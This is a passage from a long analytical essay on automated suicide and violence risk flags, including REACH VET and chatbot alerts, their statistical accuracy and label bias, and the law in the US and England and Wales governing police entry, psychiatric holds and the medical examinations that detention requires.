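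The VA has other risk tools, including one that flags veterans who have access to a gun and an active opioid use disorder, as Government Executive (2025) reports. If two tools flag the same veteran, a clinician cannot simply multiply their likelihood ratios, because both flags may be based on the same entries in his record. In that case, the second flag adds little information.

### A rough estimate for chatbots

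Nobody has published a comparable study of chatbot flags, but two figures from OpenAI allow a very rough calculation. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports that in October 2025 the company estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users expressed suicidal intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that about 1,500 people a week might talk to ChatGPT about suicide and then kill themselves. If all 1,500 were among the 1.2 million, and software flagged everyone in that group, about one flagged person in 800 would die by suicide.

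Both inputs are weak. ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned* explains that Altman reached his number by taking a tenth of 15,000 weekly suicides worldwide, a tenth being roughly ChatGPT users' share of the world's population. That assumes that users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else and that all of those who die had discussed suicide with the chatbot, but nobody matched deaths to conversations. The starting figure may also be a little high, since the World Health Organization's estimate of 720,000 suicides a year is about 13,800 a week.

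OpenAI estimated the 1.2 million from the content of conversations, which cannot show how many users meant what they wrote. It is also a weekly figure, so the same person may be counted in many different weeks. Altman's guess would imply that one in 800 of these users died within a year if they were entirely new people every week, or about one in 15 if they were the same people every week. The true share could be almost anywhere between those figures, or lower than both if many of the people who died never wrote anything alarming.

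The calculation also counts only deaths. Many more people attempt suicide than die by it, so a flag would be right more often if attempts counted. Flags would also be right more often if a human reviewer dismissed the obvious jokes and stories, but OpenAI has not published how well its reviewers do this. Flags for planned mass violence are less likely to be right, because so few people ever commit it.

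### Learning who was detained

The models discussed so far predict self-harm or death, but researchers have also built models that predict involuntary hospitalization. A high score from one of these means that a patient resembles people whom doctors and police have detained, which is not the same as being dangerous.

*Predicting involuntary hospitalization in psychiatry* (Silva, Gholam and colleagues, 2021) covers all 25,584 psychiatric admissions with a known legal status in the Swiss canton of Vaud from 2013 to 2017. About 38% were involuntary. The team built three models from patients' characteristics and details of the referral, then tested them on 4,484 admissions not used to build them. The models correctly identified 54% to 58% of the involuntary admissions and 81% to 86% of the voluntary ones.

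At those rates, a prediction of involuntary admission would be right about two-thirds of the time. That is far more often than for REACH VET, mostly because the base rate was higher. Everyone in the Swiss data was already entering a psychiatric hospital, more than a third of them involuntarily.

The simplest of the three models used only an aggression rating, the source of the referral and the main diagnosis. Of the patients with at least moderately severe aggression, 68% were involuntary if someone else had referred them and 21% if they had come by themselves. Among less aggressive patients, 46% were involuntary if the referral came from a family doctor, a hospital or a court, and 20% if it came from the patient, a relative or an outpatient psychiatrist.

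Some of this may be because family doctors see people in worse crises. But Swiss law allows involuntary admission when someone needs care that nobody can provide another way, even if there is no danger. Silva and colleagues also cite research in which family doctors found the legal criteria harder to apply and wrote the poorest commitment certificates. Silva and colleagues built a model suited to their aim of finding where training and alternatives could reduce coercion, but it would be a poor guide to whom a hospital should detain next.

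*Identification of risk factors for involuntary psychiatric hospitalization*, a study from Cologne, shows the same problem. Diagnosis was the strongest predictor, but the admitting hospital, arrival outside regular hours and a lack of earlier outpatient care also mattered. Going to a different hospital does not make a person more dangerous, and neither does seeing a stricter physician, as in Allegheny County.

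In *Predicting involuntary admission among patients with psychotic disorder* (2022), Perfalk, Hansen and colleagues assembled the records of more than 120,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark, about 10,000 of whom had a psychotic disorder, to train models that predict involuntary admission. The data include diagnoses, blood tests and written text. The text can contain details that no diagnosis code covers, such as a threat or a recent loss. It can also contain the phrases doctors use when they are already considering detention, and a model trained on those would predict the doctors' decisions very well.

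#### Why more data can make this worse

Statisticians call this problem label bias. It arises when the label, the outcome recorded in the training data, is a stand-in for what the designers care about. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, show that extra information can improve predictions of the stand-in while worsening predictions of the real outcome. Their main example is arrest as a stand-in for crime, and the same reasoning applies to holds.

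Suppose two men have each had three holds. The police readily take people to hospital in the first man's district but seldom do in the second's. Less alarming behavior can lead to a hold in the first district, so the first man has probably been the less dangerous of the two. He is also more likely to be held again, because of where he lives. Including district in a model will therefore make it better at predicting a man's next hold but worse at predicting whether he is dangerous.

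The general result concerns a true outcome Y, a recorded stand-in Y′, the information X already in the model (in the example, the number of past holds) and a further item Z (how readily the local police detain people). Suppose that among people with the same X, Y′ tends to rise with Z while Y tends to fall. If the model's prediction changes linearly with Z, then a model without Z predicts Y at least as well, measured by average squared error.

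Checking for this is difficult because the true outcome often can't be observed. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate crimes in part of their work, since police records show only arrests. Hospital records have a similar gap, because nobody can know what a detained person would have done at home. And if a hospital uses the model's flags to decide whom to hold, then retrains the model on those holds, each new version may seem to confirm the last.

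Models trained on suicide deaths largely avoid this problem. But a coroner may misclassify a death, and an attempt enters the data only if the person reaches a hospital and a clinician records it as an attempt.

### Differences between groups

The original REACH VET model gave priority to white men and ignored survivors of sexual violence, according to *VA uses a suicide prevention algorithm to decide who gets extra help* (2024), a Fuller Project investigation published in The Markup. The VA's head of suicide prevention, Matthew Miller, said the agency had considered military sexual trauma but left it out because it was not among the most powerful predictors.

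Even if that explanation is true of veterans overall, women may still be worse off. More than 90% of the patients in the REACH VET evaluations were men, so a factor that matters mainly for women can add little to the model's overall performance. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* reports that the suicide rate among women veterans rose 24% between 2020 and 2021, nearly four times the increase among men. REACH VET 2.0 includes military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence, and it no longer uses race or ethnicity. Oak Ridge's summary describes its performance as equitable across demographic groups.

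Dropping race from a model does not guarantee that it will work equally well for every group. The worst example in Spittal's review comes from an American Indian health service in the Southwest, where Haroz and colleagues tested a model on 16,835 patients. It flagged 37% of those who harmed themselves within 90 days and 28% of those who did not. The flag was of little use, because it raised a patient's estimated risk only from 1.9% to 2.5%.

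A model that flags one group more often than another is not necessarily unfair. Veterans with recent involvement in the criminal legal system made up 0.8% of VA patients and 11.8% of those flagged by REACH VET, even though the model did not use their legal history. They attempt suicide or die by it about ten times as often as VA patients overall. When Harris's team counted both attempts and deaths, the flags were right for 6.8% of those flagged in this group and 5.2% of all flagged patients. A fair comparison has to consider how many people are flagged in each group, how often the flags are right, and how many cases they miss.

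A migration background was a risk factor for involuntary hospitalization in Cologne, but in Vaud voluntary and involuntary patients did not differ significantly by nationality or sex. A model trained in one place may apply local patterns of detention to another place where they do not hold.

Whether a flag treats people unfairly also depends on what follows it. Critics of REACH VET complained that women at risk were missing out on help. If the flag led to detention instead, the groups it named most often would have the stronger complaint.

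### When the response is a phone call

Defenders of these models argue that a flag does not have to be right very often if it leads only to an offer of help. In REACH VET, for example, a coordinator alerts the patient's clinician, who reviews the treatment and tries to contact the patient. A veteran who did not need the call loses a few minutes and may even be glad of it. By December 2018, clinicians had tried to contact 85.5% of newly flagged patients and reached 71% of those they tried.

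Cost studies give this argument some support. Spittal and colleagues describe a simulation in which a program of contact and follow-up could be cost-effective if the model had a specificity of 95% and a sensitivity of at least 17%. For cognitive behavioral therapy, a structured talking treatment, the sensitivity had to be at least 36%. The pooled models meet both thresholds. Seyedsalehi's team adds that services with limited staff have to set priorities. Without models, the team notes, they rely on clinicians' judgment alone, and its accuracy is also open to question.

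Spittal and colleagues object that a model with a sensitivity below 50% misses most of the people who could have benefited, and that staff may wrongly feel reassured about them. They would rather assess the needs of everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm and offer them all effective aftercare. That is a good approach when the group is small enough, but the VA could hardly do the same for six million patients every month.

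### When the response is detention

The case for tolerating false alarms depends on their doing little harm. Let p be the chance that a flagged person will come to harm without help, B the benefit of acting when harm was coming, and H the harm of acting when it was not. Acting does more good than harm on average only if p is greater than H divided by (B + H).

If an unnecessary phone call does a thousandth as much harm as a necessary one does good, calling is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 0.1%. If an unnecessary hold does a fifth as much harm as a necessary one does good, a hold is worthwhile only when the risk is above about 17%. These ratios are illustrative, and people will disagree about the right ones. But a patient flagged by REACH VET has a 5.2% chance of an attempt or death within a month, which is easily enough to justify a call and well below what would justify a hold.

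Researchers have rarely done this calculation for real models. Seyedsalehi and colleagues reviewed 167 models and found this kind of analysis for only seven, which came from two studies. The researchers in both studies used the results to choose a cut-off instead of first deciding how bad a false alarm would be compared with a missed case.

By the VA's numbers, if hospitals detained all 6,276 patients flagged in an average month, about 325 of them would otherwise have attempted suicide or died by it within 30 days, and about 5,950 would not. A 72-hour hold covers a tenth of that period. If the risk were spread evenly over the month, about one patient in 190 would have attempted suicide or died by it during the hold. The risk may well be higher in the first few days, but it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion that few of those held would have done so in that time.

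Detention may not help even the patients who are truly at risk. In McCarthy and colleagues' evaluation, 0.28% of patients flagged by REACH VET died by suicide within six months. The preliminary estimate from Allegheny County was that hospitalization raised the risk of death by suicide or overdose by 1.0 percentage point. Those patients were a different group, but if even a third of that effect applied to flagged veterans, detaining all of them would cause more deaths than it could prevent.

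## When may police detain someone because of a flag?

A flag usually justifies a police visit. By itself, it will rarely justify entering a home without a warrant or taking someone to a hospital, because both require evidence of current danger. The main exception is a flag that includes evidence of an emergency in progress, such as a message from someone who has just taken an overdose. No court in the United States or in England and Wales appears to have ruled on whether a software flag can justify a psychiatric detention, so the answer depends on rules that courts and legislatures made for reports from people.

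| Police act | United States | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting | No minimum level of suspicion | No minimum level of suspicion, but police policy limits when officers go |
| Entering a home without a warrant or consent | An objectively reasonable basis for believing that someone inside is seriously injured or about to be | To save "life or limb", under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 |
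| Taking a person to hospital | The state's detention criteria and, in most federal circuits, probable cause to believe the person is dangerous | Section 136: the person appears mentally disordered and in immediate need of care or control, and is not in a private home |

### Visiting and entering a home in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. Knocking on a door is neither a search nor a seizure, so officers may follow up even a vague flag by walking up to a house and asking to talk, as any visitor may. The resident may refuse to answer.

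Whether police may enter a home is a separate question. In *Caniglia v. Strom* (2021), Edward Caniglia put a handgun on the dining table during an argument and told his wife to shoot him. She spent the night at a hotel, could not reach him the next morning and asked the police for a welfare check. He told the officers on his porch that he was not suicidal but agreed to go to a hospital, allegedly after they promised not to take his guns. After he left, they entered the house and took two guns.

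A federal appeals court approved the entry as "community caretaking", meaning police work unrelated to crime, such as helping stranded motorists. The Supreme Court unanimously held that caretaking alone does not justify entering a home without a warrant, but it did not forbid entry in an emergency. It also did not decide whether the officers could lawfully have taken Caniglia to hospital against his will, which Justice Samuel Alito listed among the questions still open.

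*Case v. Montana* (2026) settled how strong the evidence of an emergency must be. William Case told his former girlfriend on the phone that he was going to kill himself. She heard a click, then a pop, then nothing. Officers knew that he had threatened suicide before and had once seemed to try to provoke police into shooting him. They saw an empty holster through the windows, along with a notepad they thought held a suicide note, and nobody answered when they shouted. They went in after about 40 minutes. Case, holding something that looked like a gun, threw open a closet curtain, and an officer shot him in the abdomen. He survived, and a jury convicted him of assaulting an officer.

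The Court unanimously upheld the entry. Officers need "an objectively reasonable basis for believing" that an occupant is seriously injured or faces imminent serious injury. They do not need probable cause, which the Court considered a standard for criminal investigations. But the Court criticized Montana's judges for using a test that resembled reasonable suspicion, the lower standard for briefly stopping someone on the street.

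A flag would usually give police only part of the information the officers in *Case* had. It might contain a threat like the one Case made on the phone, but the message may be days old, and nobody at the company heard a shot. If officers knock and a calm person answers, they have little basis for entering. If nobody answers and they can see an empty pill bottle beside someone lying on the floor, they can go in whether or not the flag was reliable. Once inside, they may search only as far as the emergency and their own safety require, so they could look for the person but not go through a laptop for more messages.

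### Taking someone to hospital

An officer who detains a person for psychiatric evaluation has seized them under the Fourth Amendment, and most federal appeals courts require probable cause for this. Morgan (2024), in *Psychiatric Holds and the Fourth Amendment*, collected these courts' rulings by circuit, the group of states each court covers. The Eighth Circuit, for example, requires facts that would lead a reasonably cautious person to believe that someone poses an "emergent danger" to themselves or others. The Tenth Circuit requires "a probability or substantial chance" of danger, which need not mean more likely than not. Morgan found little guidance on which facts are enough.

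Cases that began with someone else's report give a rough idea of when police may detain someone because of a flag. In *Bailey v. Kennedy* (2003), police received a message that a man was drunk, had been depressed, and had told a neighbor he was going home to kill himself. They found him at home, drunk, and he denied being suicidal. The Fourth Circuit held that they lacked probable cause, although a judge who wanted the court to rehear the case thought the officers reasonably believed they had to do something. In *Rudolph v. Babinec* (2019), the Sixth Circuit found that officers had reason to go to a woman's door, but that a jury could find they had no probable cause to seize her. The hospital later judged her "at extremely low risk of self-harm".

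In *Dolbin v. Miller*, also from 2019, the same court granted officers qualified immunity, which shields officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. A girl had reported that her father had barricaded himself in a closet with a gun and was threatening suicide. The court held only that no settled law forbade a seizure based on a credible report of that kind, not that such a report is always enough. The girl described a weapon and a threat in progress. Most flags look more like the message in *Bailey*, which described an intention that the man then denied to the officers in person.

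The law has since become less settled in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, the states of the Eleventh Circuit. In *Marbut v. Phillips* (2026), a mother called 911 because her daughter had passed out, possibly from an overdose of the sedative GHB. The daughter woke up and refused help. One emergency technician eventually called her "sound of mind" and said she did not have to go to the hospital, but another medic still wanted to examine her. When the daughter tried to go inside to use the restroom, officers restrained her and broke her arm.

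The Eleventh Circuit granted the officers immunity and said that its older rulings requiring probable cause in such emergencies were no longer good law after *Case*. It reasoned that entering a home is more intrusive than keeping someone out of one, so if officers can enter on an objectively reasonable basis, they can seize a person outside on the same basis.

That reasoning justifies a short delay on a driveway better than it justifies a 72-hour hold. In a footnote to his concurrence in *Case*, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the common law would naturally require "a good deal more" to justify a serious loss of liberty than to excuse entering a house to save a life. *Marbut* also concerned a suspected overdose, where minutes can matter, and the officers had a separate ground for seizing her because possessing GHB is a crime. A later court could limit the ruling to medical emergencies, but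 a broad reading would make holds prompted by flags easier to defend in the circuit that includes Polk County.

Other courts may not follow. The Montana Supreme Court had said in William Case's appeal that a welfare check requires probable cause once it becomes a seizure, and the US Supreme Court did not address that point. The Sixth Circuit also used probable cause in *Booth v. Lazzara*, according to the trade publication Police1, but it decided that case on the same day as *Case* and could not have taken *Case* into account.

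State law can be stricter than the Constitution. Georgia's statute, for instance, generally lets an officer take a mentally ill person for involuntary treatment only if the person is committing an offense or a physician has authorized the trip. But as the Eleventh Circuit noted, breaking a state rule does not by itself violate the Fourth Amendment.

### Comparing a flag with an informant's tip

Courts have long dealt with police who act on information from strangers. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller said that a young man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers frisked him there and found a gun. The Supreme Court unanimously held the search unlawful. The caller's description helped the police find the right person, but it gave them no reason to believe the claim about the gun.

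*Navarette v. California* (2014) reached the opposite result, by five votes to four. A 911 caller reported that a pickup truck had just run her off the road, and she gave its license plate. Officers followed the truck for about five minutes, saw nothing wrong with the driving and stopped it anyway. The majority accepted the tip because the caller had witnessed the event, reported it promptly and used an emergency system that can trace callers. Both cases applied the reasonable suspicion standard, so a hold that requires probable cause needs stronger evidence than the tip in *Navarette*.

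A company that sends a flag is in some ways a better source than the caller in *J.L.* Police know who it is and can ask for the original messages. If an employee reviewed the flag, she has read the words firsthand. But she has seen only text, whereas the driver who called 911 in *Navarette* had experienced the dangerous act. The information is also often older, since days can pass before it reaches local officers.

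An informant also gains credibility by having been right before. Chatbot companies have not published how often their flags are right, and most of the school alerts in Lawrence, Kansas, were non-issues. A risk score from medical records comes with an error rate, but the rate does little to support detention. Veterans flagged by REACH VET have a 5.2% chance of a suicide attempt or death within a month. Courts have never set a percentage for probable cause, but 5.2% is hard to describe as a substantial chance of imminent harm.

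Officers therefore have to confirm something themselves, and *J.L.* shows which facts are useful to confirm. Matching the account to a name and address shows that they have probably found the right person, or at least the right household if someone else used the account, but not that anyone is in danger. Evidence of danger would include a loaded gun on the table, a frightened relative, the person's own answers, or messages from another source, like the screenshots that the threatened woman in Palm Beach County had kept.

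The closest precedent involves social media but no detection software. In 2012, two Marine veterans told the FBI about "increasingly threatening" Facebook posts by Brandon Raub, a man they had served with, and one sent specific examples. According to Justia's summary of *Raub v. Campbell* (2015), FBI agents interviewed Raub, then consulted a local mental health evaluator, Michael Campbell, who recommended detaining him. Campbell interviewed Raub himself before asking a magistrate for a detention order, and Raub spent seven days in hospital.

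The Fourth Circuit held that Campbell had qualified immunity. A police department might cite *Raub* to defend a hold that began with a chatbot flag, but the evidence against Raub went beyond his posts. People who knew him had reported him, agents had spoken to him, and a clinician had advised them before they acted.

### Section 136 in England and Wales

The threshold for section 136 is low, but it depends on how the person appears to the officer, and an officer who has only read a flag has not yet seen the person. The officer must also think detention is necessary in the person's interests or to protect others.

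Before detaining anyone, the officer must, if practicable, consult a doctor, nurse, approved mental health professional, paramedic or occupational therapist. The officer still makes the decision, but a nurse with access to health records may know that the person often writes such things and has an appointment tomorrow, or that they recently left hospital after a serious suicide attempt. An officer who meets a distressed stranger on a bridge may have no time to call, but one who has had a flag since the morning would find it much harder to explain why consultation was impracticable.

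Officers cannot use section 136 in a person's home, which is where many people are when they write to a chatbot. They can force entry under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act, but the High Court held in *Syed v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2010) that general concern for someone's welfare is not enough. This power does not let them take the person to hospital for psychiatric assessment. If the person will not go voluntarily, an approved mental health professional can ask a magistrate for a warrant under section 135. A doctor and an approved mental health professional must accompany the officer who carries it out.

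Police might not respond to a flag at all. Under a policy called Right Care, Right Person, they attend a health-related call only if they need to investigate a crime or if someone faces a real and immediate risk of death or serious harm. Humberside Police developed the policy, a 2023 national agreement extended it across England, and Welsh forces have since adopted it. A flag about a message sent last week would normally be a matter for health services, but a flag quoting someone who has just swallowed tablets would meet the threshold. The policy prevents some unnecessary police visits, but the mental health charity Mind and others have warned that people may get no help at all if police withdraw before health services have the staff to replace them.

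### What officers add, and what they should hand over

Officers are often the first to see a person after she has been flagged. They can ask what a message meant, notice whether she is drunk or injured, and talk with her family. A clinician who meets her two hours later, after she has ridden in a police car and changed into a hospital gown, cannot make the same observations.

But information also changes as people pass it on. In *Castro-Reyes v. City of Opa-Locka* (2026), a Florida family called 911 about a 19-year-old who was behaving strangely. His cousin said he was not violent, but the dispatch to officers described a violent family member. When the officers asked for backup, a dispatcher again called him a "violent male." A flag can pass through more steps than that call did, from software to a reviewer to the FBI to local police, and each may shorten it.

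Officers' expectations can also affect what they notice. Morgan describes *May v. City of Nahunta*, in which emergency technicians told an officer that a woman had been hitting herself in the head. The officer testified that her hair was in disarray, and the court treated this as corroboration. The hospital released her after about two hours, and she said a nurse had told her nothing was wrong with her. Messy hair is such weak evidence that an officer who had not heard the report would probably have thought nothing of it.

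The worst version of this problem is a police report that reads "subject is suicidal" when the officer knows only that a company thought so. Officers can avoid this by giving the clinician four things:

- the exact words that set off the flag, with the messages around them and, if the person was using a chatbot, its replies
- the date and time of those words, and when the police received them
- who reviewed the flag, if anyone, and any doubts the reviewer expressed
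- what the officers themselves saw and heard, including anything that suggested the person was safe

The last item matters because officers naturally write reports that justify what they did. If a man let them in, denied wanting to die and had no weapon, the clinician should learn that too.

### Police or a health-led response

The argument for sending police is strongest when someone has a gun or may already be hurt. Officers work at all hours, can enter by force in an emergency and can protect a threatened relative. *Case v. Montana and the Future of Behavioral Health Crisis Response* (Barsky, Song and colleagues, 2026) favors alternatives to police but acknowledges that crisis teams typically cannot enter private premises without permission. Such a team could not have gone into William Case's house.

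However, a police visit can also create the danger it is meant to prevent. Justice Sonia Sotomayor made this point in her concurrence in *Case*, citing research that people with serious mental health conditions are seven times as likely as the general population to die in encounters with police. In 178 cases over two years, officers shot and killed the person they had come to help. These figures do not prove that a different response would have saved them all, since some were armed and dangerous before anyone arrived. But officers also injure people who are unarmed. In *Castro-Reyes*, officers found a young man whose family had already tied his hands and feet. One officer reported using his taser about 22 times, and another punched the man in the face three times. The court granted immunity to the officers who decided to detain him but denied it to the two who used that force.

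Morgan found no conclusive evidence that crisis intervention training reduces arrests or the use of force, although it may improve officers' attitudes. Barsky and colleagues describe the evidence on co-response, in which officers and clinicians go out together, as mixed. Morgan would also change the legal standard so that, where possible, an officer's probable cause would have to rest partly on information from the person in crisis and from a credible medical professional. This would bring US law closer to the consultation duty in section 136.

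Health-led crisis teams make the first contact instead of the police. They usually consist of unarmed workers such as emergency medical technicians, social workers and people who have been through a crisis themselves, and they mostly handle calls with no clear risk of violence. Barsky and colleagues say that dozens of US jurisdictions now have these teams, and that there is growing evidence that they calm volatile situations and connect people with care.

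Such a team could respond to many flags, or a clinician could phone the person before anyone visits. When a company reports a message from the night before, there is time to find out more, unlike when a caller has just heard a gunshot. Sotomayor suggested that officers could begin by phoning the person or contacting family and friends. But Barsky and colleagues point out that law or policy may require police involvement as soon as someone expresses thoughts of harming themselves or others. Almost every flag reports such a statement. Where a rule like that applies, police will keep responding to flags about people whom a nurse could have called.

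## May a doctor rely on the flag instead of examining the person?

A doctor may not substitute the flag for an examination. California, Florida, and England and Wales all require a clinician to examine anyone a hospital means to keep against their will, and reading an alert does not count as an examination. Doctors may still use flags in other ways, but it is hard to tell where proper use ends.

A flag can be a reason to examine someone, and the doctor can weigh it during the examination as collateral information, along with reports from family and police. The flag replaces the examination when the doctor signs the papers because of it, without finding out whether the person currently meets the detention criteria.

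Many flags combine a person's words with someone else's rating of them. Suppose a chatbot company reports that a man wrote "nobody will have to worry about me after Sunday" and rates the message as an imminent risk. The man's words are evidence, as a letter or a remark to his sister would be. A doctor can ask him what he meant, and he may describe a plan to kill himself or a plan to move abroad. The rating is an opinion about those words, and he can hardly dispute it without knowing how the company reached it. A risk score from medical records may be just a number that a program computed from entries the doctor can usually read for herself.

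### What the statutes require

Before a California facility admits someone, its assessor must meet the person face to face. The January 2025 text in FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code* allows this meeting to take place over live audio and video, while an older version on Public.Law required the assessor to see the person "in person". Neither a phone call nor reading the file would satisfy the current text.

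The form that arrives with the patient also leaves the decision about admission to the facility. San Diego County's *5150 Training Manual* (2026) warns that people often wrongly call this form a "72-hour hold". It is a request for a designated facility to assess the person and decide whether admission is necessary and, if so, whether it should be voluntary. If an officer filled out the form mainly because of an alert, the facility still has to make that whole decision itself.

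Under Florida's Baker Act, a doctor who starts a hold must certify that she has examined the person within the past 48 hours, and must state the observations that support her conclusion. A doctor who has read only a flag has no observations to state. A clinician at the receiving facility must then examine the person "without unnecessary delay". Police officers and judges can start a hold without a medical examination, but the examination at the facility is still required. The statute makes collateral information part of that examination, so such information can't replace the examination.

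In England and Wales, section 12 of the Mental Health Act 1983 is stricter about physical presence. The two doctors who recommend admission must have "personally examined" the patient, either together or no more than five days apart. The applicant must have "personally seen" the patient within the previous 14 days, as Local Government Lawyer's *Divisional Court finds Mental Health Act assessments require physical attendance* explains. Section 4 allows an emergency admission of up to 72 hours on one doctor's recommendation, but that doctor must also have examined the patient.

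During the coronavirus pandemic, a court had to decide how literally to read these words. National guidance had described circumstances in which doctors might assess patients by video, but acknowledged that only the courts could say definitively whether this was lawful, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy. An NHS trust in Devon asked the court to declare remote assessments lawful. In *Devon Partnership NHS Trust v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care*, the Divisional Court refused in January 2021, holding that both phrases require the doctor to be physically present with the patient, the Law Gazette (2021) reported. The judges said they were "acutely aware" of the difficulties this caused and left any change to Parliament, according to The BMJ (2021).

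The rule has since broadened. In a 2023 case brought by another trust, in Derbyshire, the High Court held that a clinician must also see the patient in person before renewing a detention or extending a community treatment order, under which a patient lives outside hospital on set conditions. Landmark Chambers' *High Court rules that remote engagement with a mental health patient is* summarizes the judgment.

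These rulings concerned video, but under them a flag alone cannot be enough. A doctor on a video call can ask questions, hear the patient hesitate and see whether he has washed. England does not count that as a personal examination, so reading a company's summary of the patient's messages cannot count as one either. California accepts the video call, but only because the doctor and patient can see and hear each other live.

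### When an examination is too thin

Examining the patient does not by itself make a hold lawful. In two cases from New York and Connecticut, doctors examined the patient and still had to defend their actions against claims under the US Constitution.

In May 1991, Florangel Rodriguez went to Bellevue Hospital in New York for free sleeping pills. Dr. Eileen Sweeney, a second-year resident in the psychiatric emergency room, interviewed her, phoned her roommate and committed her as a danger to herself. The next day a psychiatrist, Dr. Douglas Lee, read Sweeney's notes, saw Rodriguez and agreed. A third doctor released her two days later.

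According to Sweeney's notes, Rodriguez wished she would die and would not care if a car hit her, although she had no clear plan for suicide. Rodriguez denied saying either thing. She also said the interview lasted 20 minutes, not the 80 Sweeney remembered, and that Sweeney read questions quickly from a printed form. She said Lee's interview lasted ten minutes.

The phone call is the part of the case most like a flag. The roommate told Sweeney that Rodriguez believed God had sent her to the roommate for help. Sweeney apparently took this as a sign of psychosis, but Rodriguez said she had never made the remark and that Sweeney never asked her about it. Rodriguez's expert witness, the psychiatrist Peter Stastny, called the failure to check a "glaring error".

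In *Rodriguez v. City of New York* (1995), the Second Circuit reversed a trial judge who had ruled for two doctors, Sweeney and Lee, without a trial. It held that a doctor's assessment need not turn out to be correct, but that the standard behind it must promise "some reasonable degree of accuracy". The doctor's criteria and procedures must not fall substantially below those that the medical community generally accepts. The court also rejected any suggestion that a doctor complies merely by finding that a person is dangerous. It did not decide whether Sweeney and Lee had met the standard, because the experts disagreed about what the standard was and a jury would have to choose between them.

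A hospital therefore could not defend a hold just by showing that a doctor had written "danger to self" after reading a flag. It would have to show how she reached that conclusion. If the flag had influenced her, an expert like Stastny would ask whether she had asked the patient about its contents.

The Connecticut case shows that a shared assumption can badly mislead an examiner. Brett Bolmer, who had a history of mental illness, told staff at a public housing program that he had been in a sexual relationship with his case manager. Nobody believed him, and the staff wondered whether he had erotomania, the delusion of being in a romantic relationship with another person.

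Dr. Joseph Oliveira, a psychiatrist who had never met Bolmer, then examined him. Bolmer said the examination took at most five minutes, and that Oliveira had him repeat the words "motor, tree, giraffe" but asked almost nothing else. Oliveira and the staff said it took at least 15 minutes and ended because Bolmer had become threatening. Oliveira certified him as dangerous, noting the supposed delusions, and ordered up to 15 days in hospital. Staff there strapped Bolmer to a bed and injected him with an antipsychotic drug.

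Then a hospital employee found many text messages with the case manager on Bolmer's phone, and the hospital released him after two days. The case manager denied any sexual relationship, but her employer fired her for breaking its rule against sexual or exploitive relationships with clients.

In *Bolmer v. Oliveira* (2010), the Second Circuit kept the *Rodriguez* test and explained that the test applies only to conduct that is at least grossly negligent. The court let Bolmer's claim continue. Because the appeal came before trial, the court had to assume his version of the disputed facts was true.

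Oliveira had also argued that the hospital was responsible for the commitment, since Connecticut law required its staff to examine Bolmer within 48 hours. The judges called this argument "specious". Oliveira was responsible at least for the time before the hospital made its own decision. Anyone who handles a risk flag can be similarly tempted to rely on the next person to check it. A company may expect the police to sort out the false alarms, and the police may expect a doctor to do it. If the first doctor then leaves the assessment to the doctor on the ward, a person can lose several days of freedom before anyone properly assesses them.

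### Signing before seeing the patient

No US appeals court appears to have decided whether a doctor violates the Constitution by ordering a first, short detention from documents alone. The closest case began in Lane County, Oregon, in April 1995, when police arrested Jerry Jensen after he pointed a gun out of his car window at a pedestrian. They found a loaded handgun in the car, and he smelled of alcohol. His supervisor reported that he had brought a gun to work and spoken sympathetically about shootings by disgruntled postal workers.

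In *Jensen v. Lane County* (2000), the Ninth Circuit recounts that a county mental health specialist, Richard Sherman, read the arrest documents, met Jensen in jail and recommended a psychiatric evaluation. Dr. Jeffrey Robbins, a psychiatrist under contract to the county, signed the detention order based on the police reports and Sherman's account. He did not examine Jensen until the next day, when Jensen would not cooperate, so Robbins again relied heavily on the reports. He released Jensen on the fifth day and wrote that he had seen no evidence of mental illness during the stay.

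By the time the Ninth Circuit decided *Jensen v. Lane County* (2002), Jensen had conceded that the hold was lawful when it began and complained only that Robbins had kept him two days too long. The court adopted the *Rodriguez* test and ruled for Robbins because Jensen had offered no expert evidence that Robbins had departed from accepted practice. The court did not have to decide whether Robbins should have examined Jensen before signing. Oregon's statute required Robbins to believe that Jensen was dangerous and needed emergency psychiatric care, and to consult another professional before holding him in a hospital.

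Robbins, the doctor in *Jensen*, had far more than a rating to go on. Police had seen Jensen and found his gun, coworkers had felt threatened, and a mental health specialist had just met him. A hospital might cite the case to defend a doctor who signed an order after reading a flag, but that doctor would have had much less evidence.

Even that evidence was better at showing danger than mental illness. A jury found in favor of Sherman and the other defendants. It also found that there was probable cause to think Jensen dangerous throughout his stay, but not to think him mentally ill throughout it. Many flags have the same weakness. A message that threatens an office full of people may be good evidence of danger without showing whether its author has a mental disorder, and a hold normally requires both.

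Not all federal appeals courts use the *Rodriguez* test, as the judges in *Bolmer* acknowledged. In *Benn v. Universal Health System* (2004), for example, the Third Circuit asked whether the doctors' conduct "shocked the conscience", given what had happened before the commitment and what they did afterwards. A cursory examination may meet that standard more easily.

Baumgarten, in a law review article on these cases, combines their facts into a fictional patient, Ms. Valero. Hospital staff commit her because she stays visibly agitated, and she spends two weeks in hospital. Only afterwards does her aunt explain that Ms. Valero had just discovered she was pregnant. A doctor who asks the patient or phones the aunt may learn something like that, but one who simply accepts someone else's assessment almost certainly won't.

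### Medical evidence under the European Convention

European human rights law addresses the quality of the medical evidence more directly than the US cases do. The European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds the United Kingdom, allows states to detain people "of unsound mind". The European Court of Human Rights set the conditions for such detention in *Winterwerp v. the Netherlands* (1979). A mayor had ordered Frits Winterwerp's emergency detention in a psychiatric hospital, and courts later extended it based on medical reports without ever hearing him.

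The Court held that, except in emergencies, objective medical expertise must establish a true mental disorder before a state detains someone. The disorder must also be serious enough to warrant compulsory confinement, and confinement may last only as long as the disorder does. Winterwerp's medical reports met these conditions. The Netherlands lost on other grounds, mainly because he had no proper chance to challenge his detention in court.

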